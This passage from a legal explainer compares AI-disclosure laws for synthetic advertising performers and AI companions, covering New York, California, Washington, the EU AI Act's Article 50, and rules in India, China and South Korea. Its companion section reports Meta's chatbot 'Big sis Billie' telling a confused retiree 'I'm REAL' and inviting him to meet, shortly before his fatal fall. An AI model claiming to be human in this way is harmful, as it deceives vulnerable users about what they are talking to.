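The advertising industry mainly objects that these laws require labels on advertisements that mislead nobody. In August 2026, TechNet (2026), a technology trade group, and its allies asked California's legislators to limit the requirement to uses likely to deceive a reasonable consumer about a material claim or characteristic of the product. They had earlier given the example of blurry AI-generated figures placed behind a product for atmosphere. They also argued that people who see labels everywhere learn to ignore them,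 even the important ones. The 4As, an association of advertising agencies, had opposed New York's bill in 2025. Its article *New York Synthetic Performer Disclosure Bill Draws Industry Opposition* predicted that the bill would create uncertainty for brands and damage creative work. MediaPost's *Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026) quotes the industry's complaint that California's law "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech".

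TechNet's amendment would have removed most of what was new in the bill, because California already prohibited misleading advertising. In *California's Senate Bill 1050 takes a narrower approach*, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, suggested requiring disclosure only when a synthetic performer appears as a real customer, much as advertisers now add "actor portrayal" to staged testimonials. This would also have removed most of what was new, because the FTC's Guides already call for a disclosure in that situation.

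California's legislature addressed the constitutional objection in the act itself. It declared that consumers have a substantial interest in knowing about synthetic performers they could reasonably mistake for humans, and that the label is a "purely factual commercial disclosure". The act does not restrict the use of synthetic performers or require any other change to the advertisement.

That wording comes from the US Supreme Court's case law on the First Amendment. When a government restricts truthful advertising, courts apply the test from *Central Hudson* (1980), which requires a substantial government interest and a carefully designed restriction. Required disclosures usually face an easier test, which comes from *Zauderer* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court held that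 Ohio could require this information because an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding plain facts. Under *Zauderer*, a state may compel a factual and uncontroversial statement about what the advertiser offers if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

The statement "No human performer is depicted" is certainly factual and seems uncontroversial, so challengers would do better to argue that there was no deception to prevent. In *Zauderer* the missing fact could cost a client money, whereas a buyer of Mara's cream gets the same cream whether or not Mara exists. The advertising lawyer Robert Freund made a similar point to Bloomberg Law, questioning whether merely mistaking a synthetic person for a real one harms anyone in a way that matters.

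The Senate Judiciary Committee thought the state probably had a substantial interest, for two reasons. First, synthetic performers can look flawless in ways no human can, which may itself deceive consumers. This is persuasive for skincare, where Mara's complexion is effectively a claim about the product, but much less so for car insurance. Second, consumers may want to know whether a company hires human actors. Some courts could find this a weak basis for requiring a label. In 1996, the federal appeals court that covers New York ruled against a Vermont law requiring labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone, holding that consumer curiosity alone did not justify the requirement.

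New York's official justification may also make its law harder to defend in court. According to the law firm MSK, the bill's sponsors wrote that unlabelled synthetic performers "contribute to a false news narrative" and make it harder to tell fact from fiction. That concern has little to do with whether an advertisement misleads people about what they are buying. Both governors also presented their laws as protection for workers, which is even further from the interest in *Zauderer*, preventing deception.

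The burden that a label places on an advertisement also matters. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court rejected notices that California required pregnancy centres to give, partly because a long notice could drown out a short advertisement. SB 1050's suggested wordings are five or six words long, so they take up little of a 30-second video, but opponents have a stronger argument about very short radio advertisements.

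A court could therefore uphold the laws for an ad in which a photorealistic AI-generated woman recommends skincare and reject them for incidental uses. California's "prominently" test gives the state some protection against that result, but New York's law has no such test. Both laws have severability clauses, so their other provisions could survive if a court struck one down. As of August 31, 2026, Croke Fairchild knew of no major lawsuit directly challenging New York's law.

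### The federal attempt to override state AI laws

Hours after Hochul signed New York's bill, the White House issued an executive order against state regulation of AI. The order directed the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court and made some federal funding, including broadband funding, conditional on states not having "onerous" AI laws. Davis+Gilbert's *AI Legal Updates* (2025) describes the order as a call for a single national law that would pre-empt, or override, dozens of state laws.

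An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself. That would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, so advertisers still have to comply with New York's law. Lawyers also disagree about whether the order was meant to cover such a rule, which regulates advertisements and not the design of AI models. But the order directs the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may compel AI developers or deployers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The federal government could therefore use the advertisers' First Amendment argument against these labels. California still enacted SB 1050 nine months after the order.

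Hawaii's position is less clear. Kelley Drye's *Hawaii Enacts a "Synthetic Performer" Law* and Net Influencer both report that the state adopted a law virtually identical to New York's in the summer of 2026. A report on one bill by the Hawaii House Committee on Judiciary and Hawaiian Affairs (2026) describes a disclosure duty for synthetic performers, but the final version of that bill, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), signed on July 14, does not include one. It prohibits advertisements from using realistic imitations of actual people without their consent. Mara does not imitate a real person, so this act would not require a label on her videos.

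### Labels in India, China and South Korea

The Advertising Standards Council of India, the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, issued a rule for virtual influencers in 2021. Like New York's law, it requires disclosure even without proof that anyone was misled. But it covers virtual influencers as a type of endorser and requires this disclosure in addition to the ordinary sponsorship label, and the council cannot fine those who ignore it. Since February 2026, binding government rules on information technology have also required services that generate realistic synthetic images, video or audio to label them, and large social media platforms to ask users whether their uploads are synthetic.

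China's rules are much broader than the American ones. The *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since September 1, 2025, cover AI-generated content whether or not it is an advertisement or shows a person. Generation services must add visible or audible labels to content that could confuse the public and put hidden labels in the file's metadata. People who post AI-generated content must declare it, and platforms must check for the hidden labels. If the skincare company showed Mara's videos in China, it would have to declare them as AI-generated even if they featured only a talking jar of cream.

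South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It requires companies that offer AI products or services to tell users clearly when images, sound or video that are hard to distinguish from reality come from AI. Because this duty applies to AI businesses, it may not cover an advertiser that only uses someone else's video generator. In December 2025, after a rise in food and medicine promotions with fake experts, the government announced that it would also require people who post AI-made advertisements to label them.

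## What the EU AI Act requires of personas that publish and personas that converse

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act imposes four transparency duties on companies that supply or use certain kinds of AI system. All four have applied since August 2, 2026. What the system does determines which duty applies, so Mara's chat and her videos come under different paragraphs of the article. New York and California wrote their labelling laws for advertisements, but the AI Act has no separate category for advertisements or virtual influencers.

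| Paragraph | Who owes the duty | What it requires | Where it matters for Mara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider | Design the system so that people learn they are interacting with AI | The chat |
| 50(2) | Provider | Put machine-readable marks in generated images, video, audio and text | The tools that generate her videos and replies |
| 50(3) | Deployer | Tell people that an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system is in operation | The chat, if it analyses voices, faces or typing rhythm |
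| 50(4) | Deployer | Disclose that a deep fake is AI-made, and label some AI-written text on matters of public interest | The videos and perhaps some captions |

Most of the practical detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). In a covering communication of July 20, the European Commission (2026) approved their content but postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on November 5, includes the translations and describes the guidelines as adopted. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

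### Providers and deployers

A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than a personal, non-professional activity. Having authority means taking responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used. It does not require technical control. One company can be both.

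Mara's owner sells the chat under its own brand, so it is most likely the chat's provider even if a contractor built the chat around another company's language model. If the owner had licensed a finished chatbot and used it unchanged under the vendor's name, the vendor would be the provider. The owner is the deployer for the videos because it decides to generate Mara and chooses what she does in them. Its employees are not separate deployers, and the owner remains the deployer if it gives the work to freelancers under its control.

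A company outside the EU has the same duties if it foresees that people in the EU will see its content. The European Commission considers posting a deep fake on the globally accessible internet enough to meet this condition. An American owner would need to label Mara's videos for viewers in Munich, even if it mainly wanted to sell creams in Los Angeles.

Deployer duties do not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a hobbyist can post pictures of an invented woman on social media without a label. But the Commission treats anyone who regularly earns money from this, or does it as part of a business, as a professional. Mia Zelu's makers could be a borderline case, since they invited collaborations on her profile before it seemed to have earned anything.

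### What the chat must tell its users

Article 50(1) requires providers to design interactive AI systems so that people are told they are interacting with AI. The European Commission lists AI companions, avatars and social media bots among the systems this rule covers.

Article 50(1) applies only when people interact directly with an AI system. When fans message Aitana López, it does not apply if an agency employee writes the replies, or if a language model drafts them and the employee properly reviews and sends each one. Consumer law may still treat it as misleading for an employee to write as a fictional woman. Once the system sends replies by itself, its provider must give the notice, even if an employee could have stepped in. A service that mixes human and AI replies needs to disclose which ones come from AI.

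A provider does not have to give notice if someone like the "average consumer" in EU consumer law would find it obvious that they are interacting with an AI, but the Commission applies this exception narrowly. The provider has to consider everyone who is reasonably likely to use the system, and an average member of that audience must have almost no doubt. It is not enough that people generally know chatbots exist. A human profile picture or a capacity for advanced personalised conversation makes the AI less obvious.

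The Commission's examples of obvious AI include a coding assistant available only to professional developers and a computer-controlled character in a single-player video game. Mara's chat, by contrast, shows a photorealistic woman, remembers what subscribers confide and is open to the general public, so her owner could not rely on the exception for obvious AI. Replika's developer has a better argument, because users build their own companion. But the Commission does not allow the exception where children, elderly people or others for whom the AI is less obvious may use the system, and most consumer apps have such users.

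Providers can choose the form of the notice, but the European Commission rules out several common ones. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the system an "assistant", which could also describe a human employee. "Services on this website use AI" is too general because users cannot tell from it which replies come from AI. "This system uses LLMs" names the technology (large language models) but does not explain what it means for the user. A hidden watermark is also insufficient because users cannot perceive it.

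"Meet Mara, your personal skincare assistant" would therefore be inadequate. The company could comply by opening the chat with a clearly visible notice that says "Mara is an AI system, not a person", and it could keep a small "AI" badge next to her name. If teenagers are likely to use the chat, the wording must be easy for them to understand. In a voice chat, Mara would have to speak the notice, because the Commission does not accept a distinctive tone on its own.

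### When one notice is not enough

The notice must appear no later than the person's first interaction with the system. The Commission expects one prominent notice to suffice in most cases, but elsewhere in its guidelines it calls for the information at least once at the start of an interactive session. The difference does not matter for someone who asks a shop's chatbot about a delivery, because they have only one session. A subscriber who talks to an AI companion every evening starts a new session each time, so the cautious course would be to repeat the notice each time.

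Companions are likely to need more than this, because the European Commission considers periodic reminders likely to be necessary in riskier settings. It names AI companions as an example of systems to which people may form emotional attachments, and also mentions health advice and long conversations in which users may be distressed. Mara's chat could involve all of these if a subscriber with severe acne confides in her for months. The guidelines do not set an interval, so the company has to decide how often to remind its subscribers and be ready to defend its choice. It also has to avoid reminding them too often, because the Commission warns that people stop paying attention to notices they see all the time.

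The system must also disclose that it is AI whenever a user asks about its nature. Even if the user never asks "Are you human?", the provider has to ensure disclosure when the conversation suggests that the user is probably confused. If a subscriber asks Mara what she does about her own breakouts, a truthful answer would be that she is an AI system and has no skin. An in-character reply about her morning routine would reinforce the subscriber's mistake.

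The guidelines also require AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or purchases, to disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. Lu's WhatsApp service, which can complete a purchase inside the chat, resembles such an agent. If Mara could place orders, her owner would have to design her to identify the company behind her. Article 50(1) itself mentions only that people are interacting with AI, so this requirement, like several others, depends on the Commission's interpretation.

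### Why inferring mood from messages needs no notice

Article 50(3) requires deployers of emotion recognition systems to tell people when such a system is operating. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which is data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or a voice. Typed words are not biometric data, so the rule does not cover a companion that infers mood only from the words a subscriber types.

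The clearest guidance on what counts as emotion recognition comes from the Act's ban on its use in workplaces and schools, which relies on the same definition as Article 50(3). CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* both report that a system that infers emotions from written text falls outside the ban because it does not use biometric data. The law firm Freshfields adds that keystroke patterns do count as biometric data. The same distinctions should apply to Article 50(3).

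Suppose a subscriber writes, "He left, and I look awful." Mara's system could classify her as lonely and insecure about her looks, and Article 50(3) would not require the company to tell her. If the system drew the same conclusion from a tremor in her voice or the rhythm of her typing, the company, as deployer, would have to inform her. The distinction reflects lawmakers' concern about intrusive biometric technology, but it does not depend on how much a company learns about someone, since a message can reveal a person's mood more plainly than a tremor can.

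Even when the duty applies, the deployer only has to disclose that the system is in use. The European Commission explains that the AI Act does not require the deployer to say why, although data protection law may. A subscriber could learn from the notice that Mara analyses her voice for emotions, but not whether the company uses the result to comfort her or to time an offer.

### When an invented person counts as a deep fake

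The main duty for Mara's videos is in Article 50(4), which requires deployers to disclose a deep fake's artificial origin. The Act defines a deep fake as a picture, recording or video that AI has made or altered, that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and that someone would wrongly take to be authentic or truthful. The Commission divides this definition into four conditions: the content must appreciably resemble something, that thing must be "existing", it must belong to one of the listed categories, and the content must falsely appear authentic or truthful.

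The word "existing" makes it unclear whether the condition covers virtual influencers. An AI-generated video of a real film star selling face cream clearly meets the condition. Mara resembles no identifiable person, so on a literal reading her videos do not meet it. New York and California avoided this problem by defining synthetic performers as people who are not identifiable.

The European Commission reads the word more broadly. In its view, the simulated person need only resemble someone who exists, or who could plausibly exist or have existed. It also includes "realistic AI-generated human avatars or personas" among the persons a deep fake can show. Under this reading, the condition mainly excludes things that could not exist, such as dragons or people who fly without equipment, so Mara easily meets it.

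A good argument for this reading is that Article 50 aims to reduce deception, manipulation and fraud, and an invented doctor can sell a useless supplement as effectively as a copy of a real one. The reading also leaves the word "existing" some meaning, since fantasy creatures remain outside the definition. But "existing persons" ordinarily means people who exist, and lawmakers could have written "realistic persons" if they had wanted to include invented people. A company facing a large fine could argue that the duty must be clear from the law itself and that the Commission cannot extend it through guidance.

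The labelling rule for invented influencers therefore depends on a non-binding interpretation. If the Court of Justice rejected it, Article 50(4) might still cover some of Mara's videos, such as one in which a generated image of the company's cream instantly smooths generated skin. The cream is an existing object, and the Commission's examples of deep fakes include an AI-generated product image that makes the product look better than it is. Videos in which Mara only talks to the camera probably would not be covered. The notice in her chat would still be compulsory, because Article 50(1) does not depend on whom she resembles.

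Content can meet the fourth condition even if the deployer does not intend to deceive anyone. Unlike the test for obvious AI in conversation, this test does not use an average viewer. It may be enough that the content would seem authentic to children, elderly people or others in the foreseeable audience who know less about AI. Miquela's operators could not rely on most followers knowing that she is a "robot" if a new AI-generated picture would also reach people who did not know. But her early pictures fall outside Article 50(4), however real they look, because her creators made them with conventional computer graphics.

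Whether the condition is met also depends on what people expect from the setting. The Commission does not treat an AI-generated video of mice arguing about cheese as a deep fake, even in a cheese advertisement. If a talking jar of cream replaced Mara, the jar would probably not need a visible label in Munich, but it would need one in China.

### Advertising and the lighter rule for creative works

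Deep fakes that are part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work come under a lighter rule. The deployer must still disclose them, but in a way that does not spoil the work. An advertising agency could argue that the lighter rule should cover every virtual influencer's posts because virtual influencers are fictional characters.

The guidelines reject this argument for ordinary product promotion. One of their examples is a video that focuses solely on a product's functions and shows "a realistic synthetic influencer testing out a sponsored real product". The European Commission does not regard this as a creative or fictional work, so it needs the standard label. The Commission takes the same view of a teleshopping-style video in which simulated consumers use a product. Mara's 12 videos closely resemble these examples. The examples also show that the Commission had commercial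 personas in mind when it interpreted "existing persons" broadly.

Some advertisements can still qualify as creative works, depending on the format, the setting and what the audience expects. A short film in which Mara travels through an imaginary city and the cream appears only at the end would be more likely to qualify than a product demonstration. But the lighter rule does not apply if viewers might be unsure whether they are watching fiction.

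Under a separate rule, deployers must label AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Commission gives ordinary advertising copy as an example of exempt text, but the example does not cover claims about health, consumer safety or sustainability. Mara's owner could publish an AI-written caption about her favourite scent without an AI label, but a caption about treating severe acne might need one if nobody had checked the facts. Her private replies do not count as published text.

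### When the brand is not the deployer

New York requires the business whose product is advertised to label a synthetic performer. The AI Act instead places the duty on the deployer, the party with authority over the use of AI. According to the European Commission, a company that commissions an advertisement from an agency is not a deployer if it neither decides nor controls whether and how the agency uses AI.

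If Adidas asked an agency for a shoe advertisement and the agency chose to generate the model, only the agency would have to label the advertisement. Adidas's position would be less clear if it hired a virtual influencer, because it would have chosen an artificial character while the operator might still control the tools, the prompts and the finished pictures. The Commission mentions both "whether" and "how" but does not explain what happens when a brand decides only one. A brand that also selects the face, revises the generated scenes and approves each version looks much more like a deployer.

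Mara's owner cannot use this exception even if an agency produces the videos, because the owner created the character and requires the agency to show her. The agency may also be a deployer if it decides how to use the AI system. The Commission expects deployers in such chains to take proportionate steps, such as contracts, to ensure that the label reaches the audience.

Magazines, broadcasters and social media platforms are not deployers when they only distribute other people's content. Under the AI Act, *Vogue* would therefore not have to label a page like the Guess advertisement. The duty would fall on the agency that generated the pictures, and possibly on Guess too. Article 50(4) covers images in any medium, including print.

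### What a label looks like

A deep fake label must be visible or audible without special tools, and people must receive it by the time they first see or hear the content. It must also stand out from its surroundings. The small print in the Guess advertisement would probably not meet this standard, since readers could easily miss it. A label at the start of a video may not be enough if the deployer can foresee that people will start watching in the middle, as often happens with livestreams.

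Deployers can find more specific instructions in a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on June 10, 2026. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, one section covers machine-readable marks for providers and the other covers visible labels for deployers. The second section comes with a free EU icon. Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) lists three versions: a basic icon, one for fully AI-generated content, and one for human-made content that AI has partly modified. Deployers should normally embed the icon in the content so it stays visible when someone downloads or reshares it. In user tests, people understood the basic icon better when it had a text label.

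Companies may use an equivalent label instead of the icon. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* adds that the code calls for a spoken disclaimer where a visual one is impossible, so a podcast advertisement would need a spoken one. For Mara's videos, a safe choice would be the icon for fully AI-generated content, shown throughout with the words "AI-generated" next to it, though the icon alone does not guarantee compliance.

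The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have judged the code adequate. Regulators will therefore mainly check whether signatories follow it. Other companies have to show in their own way that they comply with the Act, and can expect more requests for information. The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories by November 18. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the AI-avatar company Synthesia have signed the section for providers, and Bulgari, Lufthansa and several advertising agencies the section for deployers. The list does not include The Clueless or Higgsfield under those names.

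Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that the code gives no detailed guidance on labelling artistic and fictional works, where operators of virtual influencers are most likely to look for an exception. The code also does not cover Articles 50(1) and 50(3), so providers of AI companions cannot use it to show that their notices and reminders are adequate.

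Deployers do not have to label deep fakes that they generated before August 2, 2026, although the Commission encourages them to do so. A follower who scrolls through Aitana López's account may therefore find labels on recent pictures and none on similar pictures from 2024. If Mara's owner generated all 12 videos in July 2026, Article 50(4) would not require it to label them. But AI-written text on matters of public interest needs a label if the deployer publishes it on or after August 2, even if the AI wrote it earlier.

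### Marks that software can read

Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format and provide a means of detection. The mark can be a watermark embedded in the image or a record in the file's metadata. This duty applies to all synthetic images, video, audio and text, whether or not they show a person or deceive anyone, with exceptions such as spelling corrections and minor retouching.

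The marks have to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. According to Garina, no single technique currently achieves all of this, so the code calls for providers to combine several. People who watch one of Mara's videos will not notice the marks without a detection tool, so the owner still has to add a visible label. If the owner leaves the label off, the marks can help a platform or regulator recognise the video as AI-generated.

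The maker of the video generator normally owes this duty for Mara's videos. Her owner would owe it if it had developed its own generator. An operator could also owe it after modifying someone else's system, for example with new training data, and putting the result into service under its own name. This could affect small agencies that adapt an image model to keep a persona's face consistent, even if the model is open-source, because Article 50 has no exemption for open-source software.

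The chat's text must be marked too. The Commission allows an exception for content that people consume immediately and nobody stores, if marking it is not feasible and users know it comes from AI. Mara's owner could hardly use this exception if it stores the conversations.

Providers whose systems were on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to comply, as Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains. Newer systems had no transition period. The December deadline did not apply to the notice in Mara's chat or the visible label on her videos.

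### Fines

A company that violates Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. If Mara's owner were a small company with a turnover of €20 million, its maximum fine would be €600,000. For a cosmetics group with a turnover of €2 billion, it would be €60 million. Either company would probably owe far less in New York for leaving the label off 12 videos.

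These are upper limits, and regulators have to consider how serious and deliberate the violation was. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of Article 50, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model, which would include Meta's AI characters if they run on Meta's model.

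### The separate duty to reveal paid promotion

An AI label does not disclose who is paying for a video. In the EU, consumer law requires that disclosure and treats a persona's advertising much like a human influencer's. Under Article 7 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader misleads by omission if it fails to identify the commercial intent of a practice, the intent is not already apparent from the context, and the omission is likely to affect the average consumer's decision. Anyone acting on a trader's behalf also counts as a trader, so both Mara's owner and an agency that runs her account could be liable.

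The directive also lists practices that are always unfair, so a regulator does not need to show that they affected purchasing. These include paying for editorial content in the media to promote a product without making the payment clear, and falsely representing oneself as a consumer. If Mara poses as an ordinary customer who bought the cream, her owner risks violating the second prohibition even if the video is correctly labelled as AI-generated. The E-Commerce Directive also requires online advertising, and the company on whose behalf it appears, to be clearly identifiable.

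National courts decide whether a disclosure is clear enough. In 2017, a German appeals court ruled against the drugstore chain Rossmann over an influencer's Instagram post that had "#ad" second among six hashtags at the end. In 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a fitness influencer should have labelled a post about raspberry jam as advertising because the jam's maker had paid for the post. For viewers in Munich, Mara's owner would do best to start each post with the German word "Werbung" (advertising) and name itself as the company behind her, in addition to the AI label.

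Consumer law also applies to the chat. The European Commission notes that the use of AI may be an essential characteristic of a subscription chatbot or companion app. If it is, the seller must disclose it before the customer signs up, even if it would be obvious once the conversation began. The duty to reveal commercial intent continues after sign-up. When Mara answers a message about a lonely weekend by recommending a €60 serum, her owner must make clear that this is advertising unless the subscriber can already tell.

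## Laws that make AI companions say they are not human

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef from New Jersey, died in March 2025 after setting out to meet a woman he had been messaging on Facebook. The woman was actually Big sis Billie, an AI companion created by Meta. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) describes the case, using the chat transcript and interviews with his family. Wongbandue had a stroke in 2017, and by early 2025 he was sometimes confused. He had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood, and his wife had booked a dementia screening for him.

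The chatbot flirted with Wongbandue, said it had feelings for him and suggested meeting in person. He repeatedly asked whether it was real, and it replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It later gave him a street address in New York and a door code. While hurrying to catch a train on the evening of March 25, he fell near a parking lot and injured his head and neck, and he died three days later.

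Meta had disclosed that Billie was artificial. Text at the top of the chat read "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate", but the chatbot's first few messages pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed under Billie's name in small type. A blue check mark, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic, appeared next to the profile picture. Horwitz also obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which were more than 200 pages long and did not restrict chatbots from telling users that they were real people. Four months after Wongbandue's death, Meta's personas were still telling a Reuters reporter that they were real.

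Wongbandue's daughter thought he probably believed someone was waiting for him only because the chatbot claimed to be real. Nobody can test that, and one case doesn't show how often users are misled. But the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026) cited his case in a letter to the FTC as a reason to study how AI companions affect older people, who may be more easily confused or deceived.

### From the 2019 bot law to companion laws

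California has had a law against undisclosed bots since July 2019, but it would not have covered a case like Wongbandue's. It prohibits using a bot to deceive people in California about the content of a communication, with the intent to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity, in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. A company that clearly discloses the bot is not liable. Billie was not selling anything or discussing an election. The law could apply to Mara, who recommends creams, but a prosecutor would have to prove that her owner intended to mislead subscribers.

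The newer companion laws do not require proof of intent. New York's law took effect on November 5, 2025, and California's SB 243 on January 1, 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, these two were among the first companion chatbot laws, and SB 243 was the first with specific protections for minors. Washington and Oregon followed in 2026. MLex (2026) also lists Idaho, Connecticut and Colorado among at least seven states that have restricted how chatbots interact with minors.

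California then changed its own rules on September 10, 2026, when Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", which applies to children under 18. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported the bill.

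The table compares the notice rules in three of these states.

| | New York | California SB 243 | California SB 1119 | Washington HB 2225 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | November 5, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | July 1, 2027, for the notices | January 1, 2027 |
| What counts as a companion | A system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue | A system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship | Same as SB 243 | A system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and sustains a relationship |
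| When notice is due | At the start of an interaction, but no more than once a day | If a reasonable person would be misled | Whenever the user is a child | At the start of every interaction |
| Repetition | Every three hours | None for adults | "Periodically" in long interactions | Every three hours |
| Special notice rules for minors | None | Notice in every case and every three hours, if the operator knows the user is a minor | The whole act is for children | Every hour, if the operator knows the user is a minor or aims the chatbot at minors |
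| Who can sue | The Attorney General | Anyone injured by a violation | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm | Private individuals |

The same statutes also limit some techniques for keeping people engaged, especially minors.

### Which chatbots count as companions

New York defines an AI companion, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, as a system designed to remember earlier conversations, ask emotional questions that go beyond answering the user, and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. A system must have all three features to qualify. If a subscriber tells Mara about an argument and the system asks the next day, "Did you sleep better?", Mara probably meets the definition. If her owner programmed the system never to ask such questions, the owner could argue that the law does not apply, even if subscribers confided in her every night.

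California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is harder to avoid because its definition of a companion depends on what the system can do. A general-purpose chatbot may be able to meet someone's social needs even if its maker sells it as a writing assistant. *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that people often use all-purpose services such as ChatGPT as companions, and that many of the new bills define companions broadly.

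Both states exempt systems that only provide customer service. Lu's WhatsApp service could probably use that exemption if it only helped people find and buy products. Mara's owner could not, because Mara's chat also invites subscribers to talk about their lives. New York also exempts systems that only provide information about a company's products, but Mara's owner could not use that exemption either, for the same reason.

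New York's definition of a companion also mentions "emotional recognition algorithms" and includes those that detect emotions in text. The EU's definition of emotion recognition excludes text. New York's notice only has to state that the user is not communicating with a human, so companies do not have to tell users that such an algorithm is analysing their messages.

### Notice in every case, or only when someone would be misled

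New York and Washington require a notice whether or not users are likely to mistake the companion for a human. This makes a violation fairly easy to prove, since an investigator can open the chat and check for the notice. The disadvantage is that people who designed their own companion and know it is not human still have to see the notice.

For adults, California requires a notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into believing they were interacting with a human. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) describes Oregon's standard as similar. This standard spares users unnecessary notices, but it also lets the company judge first whether its users are confused. If the company decides its chatbot is obviously artificial and gives no notice, someone who sues must first show that a reasonable person would have been misled.

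SB 243's reasonable-person standard might not protect someone like Wongbandue, who was recovering from a stroke. Meta could have argued that a reasonable person would have noticed the letters "AI" under Billie's name, even though Wongbandue did not understand them. An opponent could have replied that "I'm REAL" could mislead a reasonable person too. The FTC's deception test takes account of vulnerable groups that a seller targets, but SB 243 does not.

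California's standard is somewhat circular. It requires a notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the companion is human. Suppose the companion's opening screen has an "AI" badge. If the reasonable person is assumed to have seen the badge, she may not be misled, and the law requires no further notice. If she is assumed not to have seen it, the law requires a notice, but the badge might be that notice. The company probably complies either way if the badge is clear enough. But if the badge is small and the companion's replies contradict it, a court would have to decide how much a reasonable person would have understood.

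### Chatbots that claim to be human

A notice would not have helped Wongbandue much if the chatbot could still contradict it. Mayer Brown (2026) explains that Washington requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human, including when a user asks. They must also prevent other statements that conflict with the notice. The rule protects adults as well as minors and prohibits answers like "I'm REAL".

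Washington's rule could also affect statements that only imply a companion is human. If Mara tells a subscriber that a serum cleared her skin, she implies that she has a body, and a regulator could argue that this conflicts with the notice. Some adults, though, want their companion to play a human character and would be annoyed if it kept breaking character. The phrase "reasonable measures" gives companies some room, but Mayer Brown's summary does not mention an exception for role play.

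Other states protect fewer people. According to Morgan Lewis, Oregon's ban on false claims of being human or sentient is one of its rules for minors. SB 1119 will require California companies to take reasonable measures to prevent a companion from telling a child that it is human, conscious or capable of emotion. Neither SB 243 nor New York's notice provision has such a rule for adults. If Mara told an adult in Los Angeles that she was a real woman, a court might find that her answer made an earlier notice unclear. The FTC could also treat the answer as deceptive if it was likely to affect what the subscriber bought.

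### How many notices Mara owes in seven hours

Suppose a subscriber talks with Mara for seven hours without a break, and that Mara counts as a companion in every state.

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) requires that an adult in New York who talks with an AI companion for six hours be told three times that it is not human: at the start, after three hours and after six. Two notices are enough if the user already received an opening notice that day. A 15-year-old would receive the same number, because New York has no separate rule for minors.

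California's SB 243 requires the company to give an adult one notice, only if a reasonable person would be misled, and sets no interval for repeating it. If the company knows the subscriber is 15, it must currently disclose that Mara is AI and repeat the notice at least every three hours, with a reminder to take a break. This makes three notices, assuming the first comes at the start.

California's rules for minors will change twice in 2027. SB 1119, as reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), deletes SB 243's rules for users known to be minors and adds new ones that start on July 1, 2027. The deletion has no delayed date, so under California's general rule it takes effect on January 1, 2027. For those six months, a 15-year-old in California will be entitled only to the notice that adults receive, unless the legislature closes the gap.

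The gap may be accidental. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of an earlier draft, recorded a complaint from the trade group TechNet that the bill overlapped with SB 243. The final act removes much of the overlap, but it removes the old rules before the new ones take effect.

| Law that applies | Adult | Minor |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 3 | 3 |
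| California, until December 31, 2026 | 0 or 1 | 3 |
| California, January 1 to June 30, 2027 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| California, from July 1, 2027 | 0 or 1 | No fixed number |
| Washington, from January 1, 2027 | 3 | 7 |

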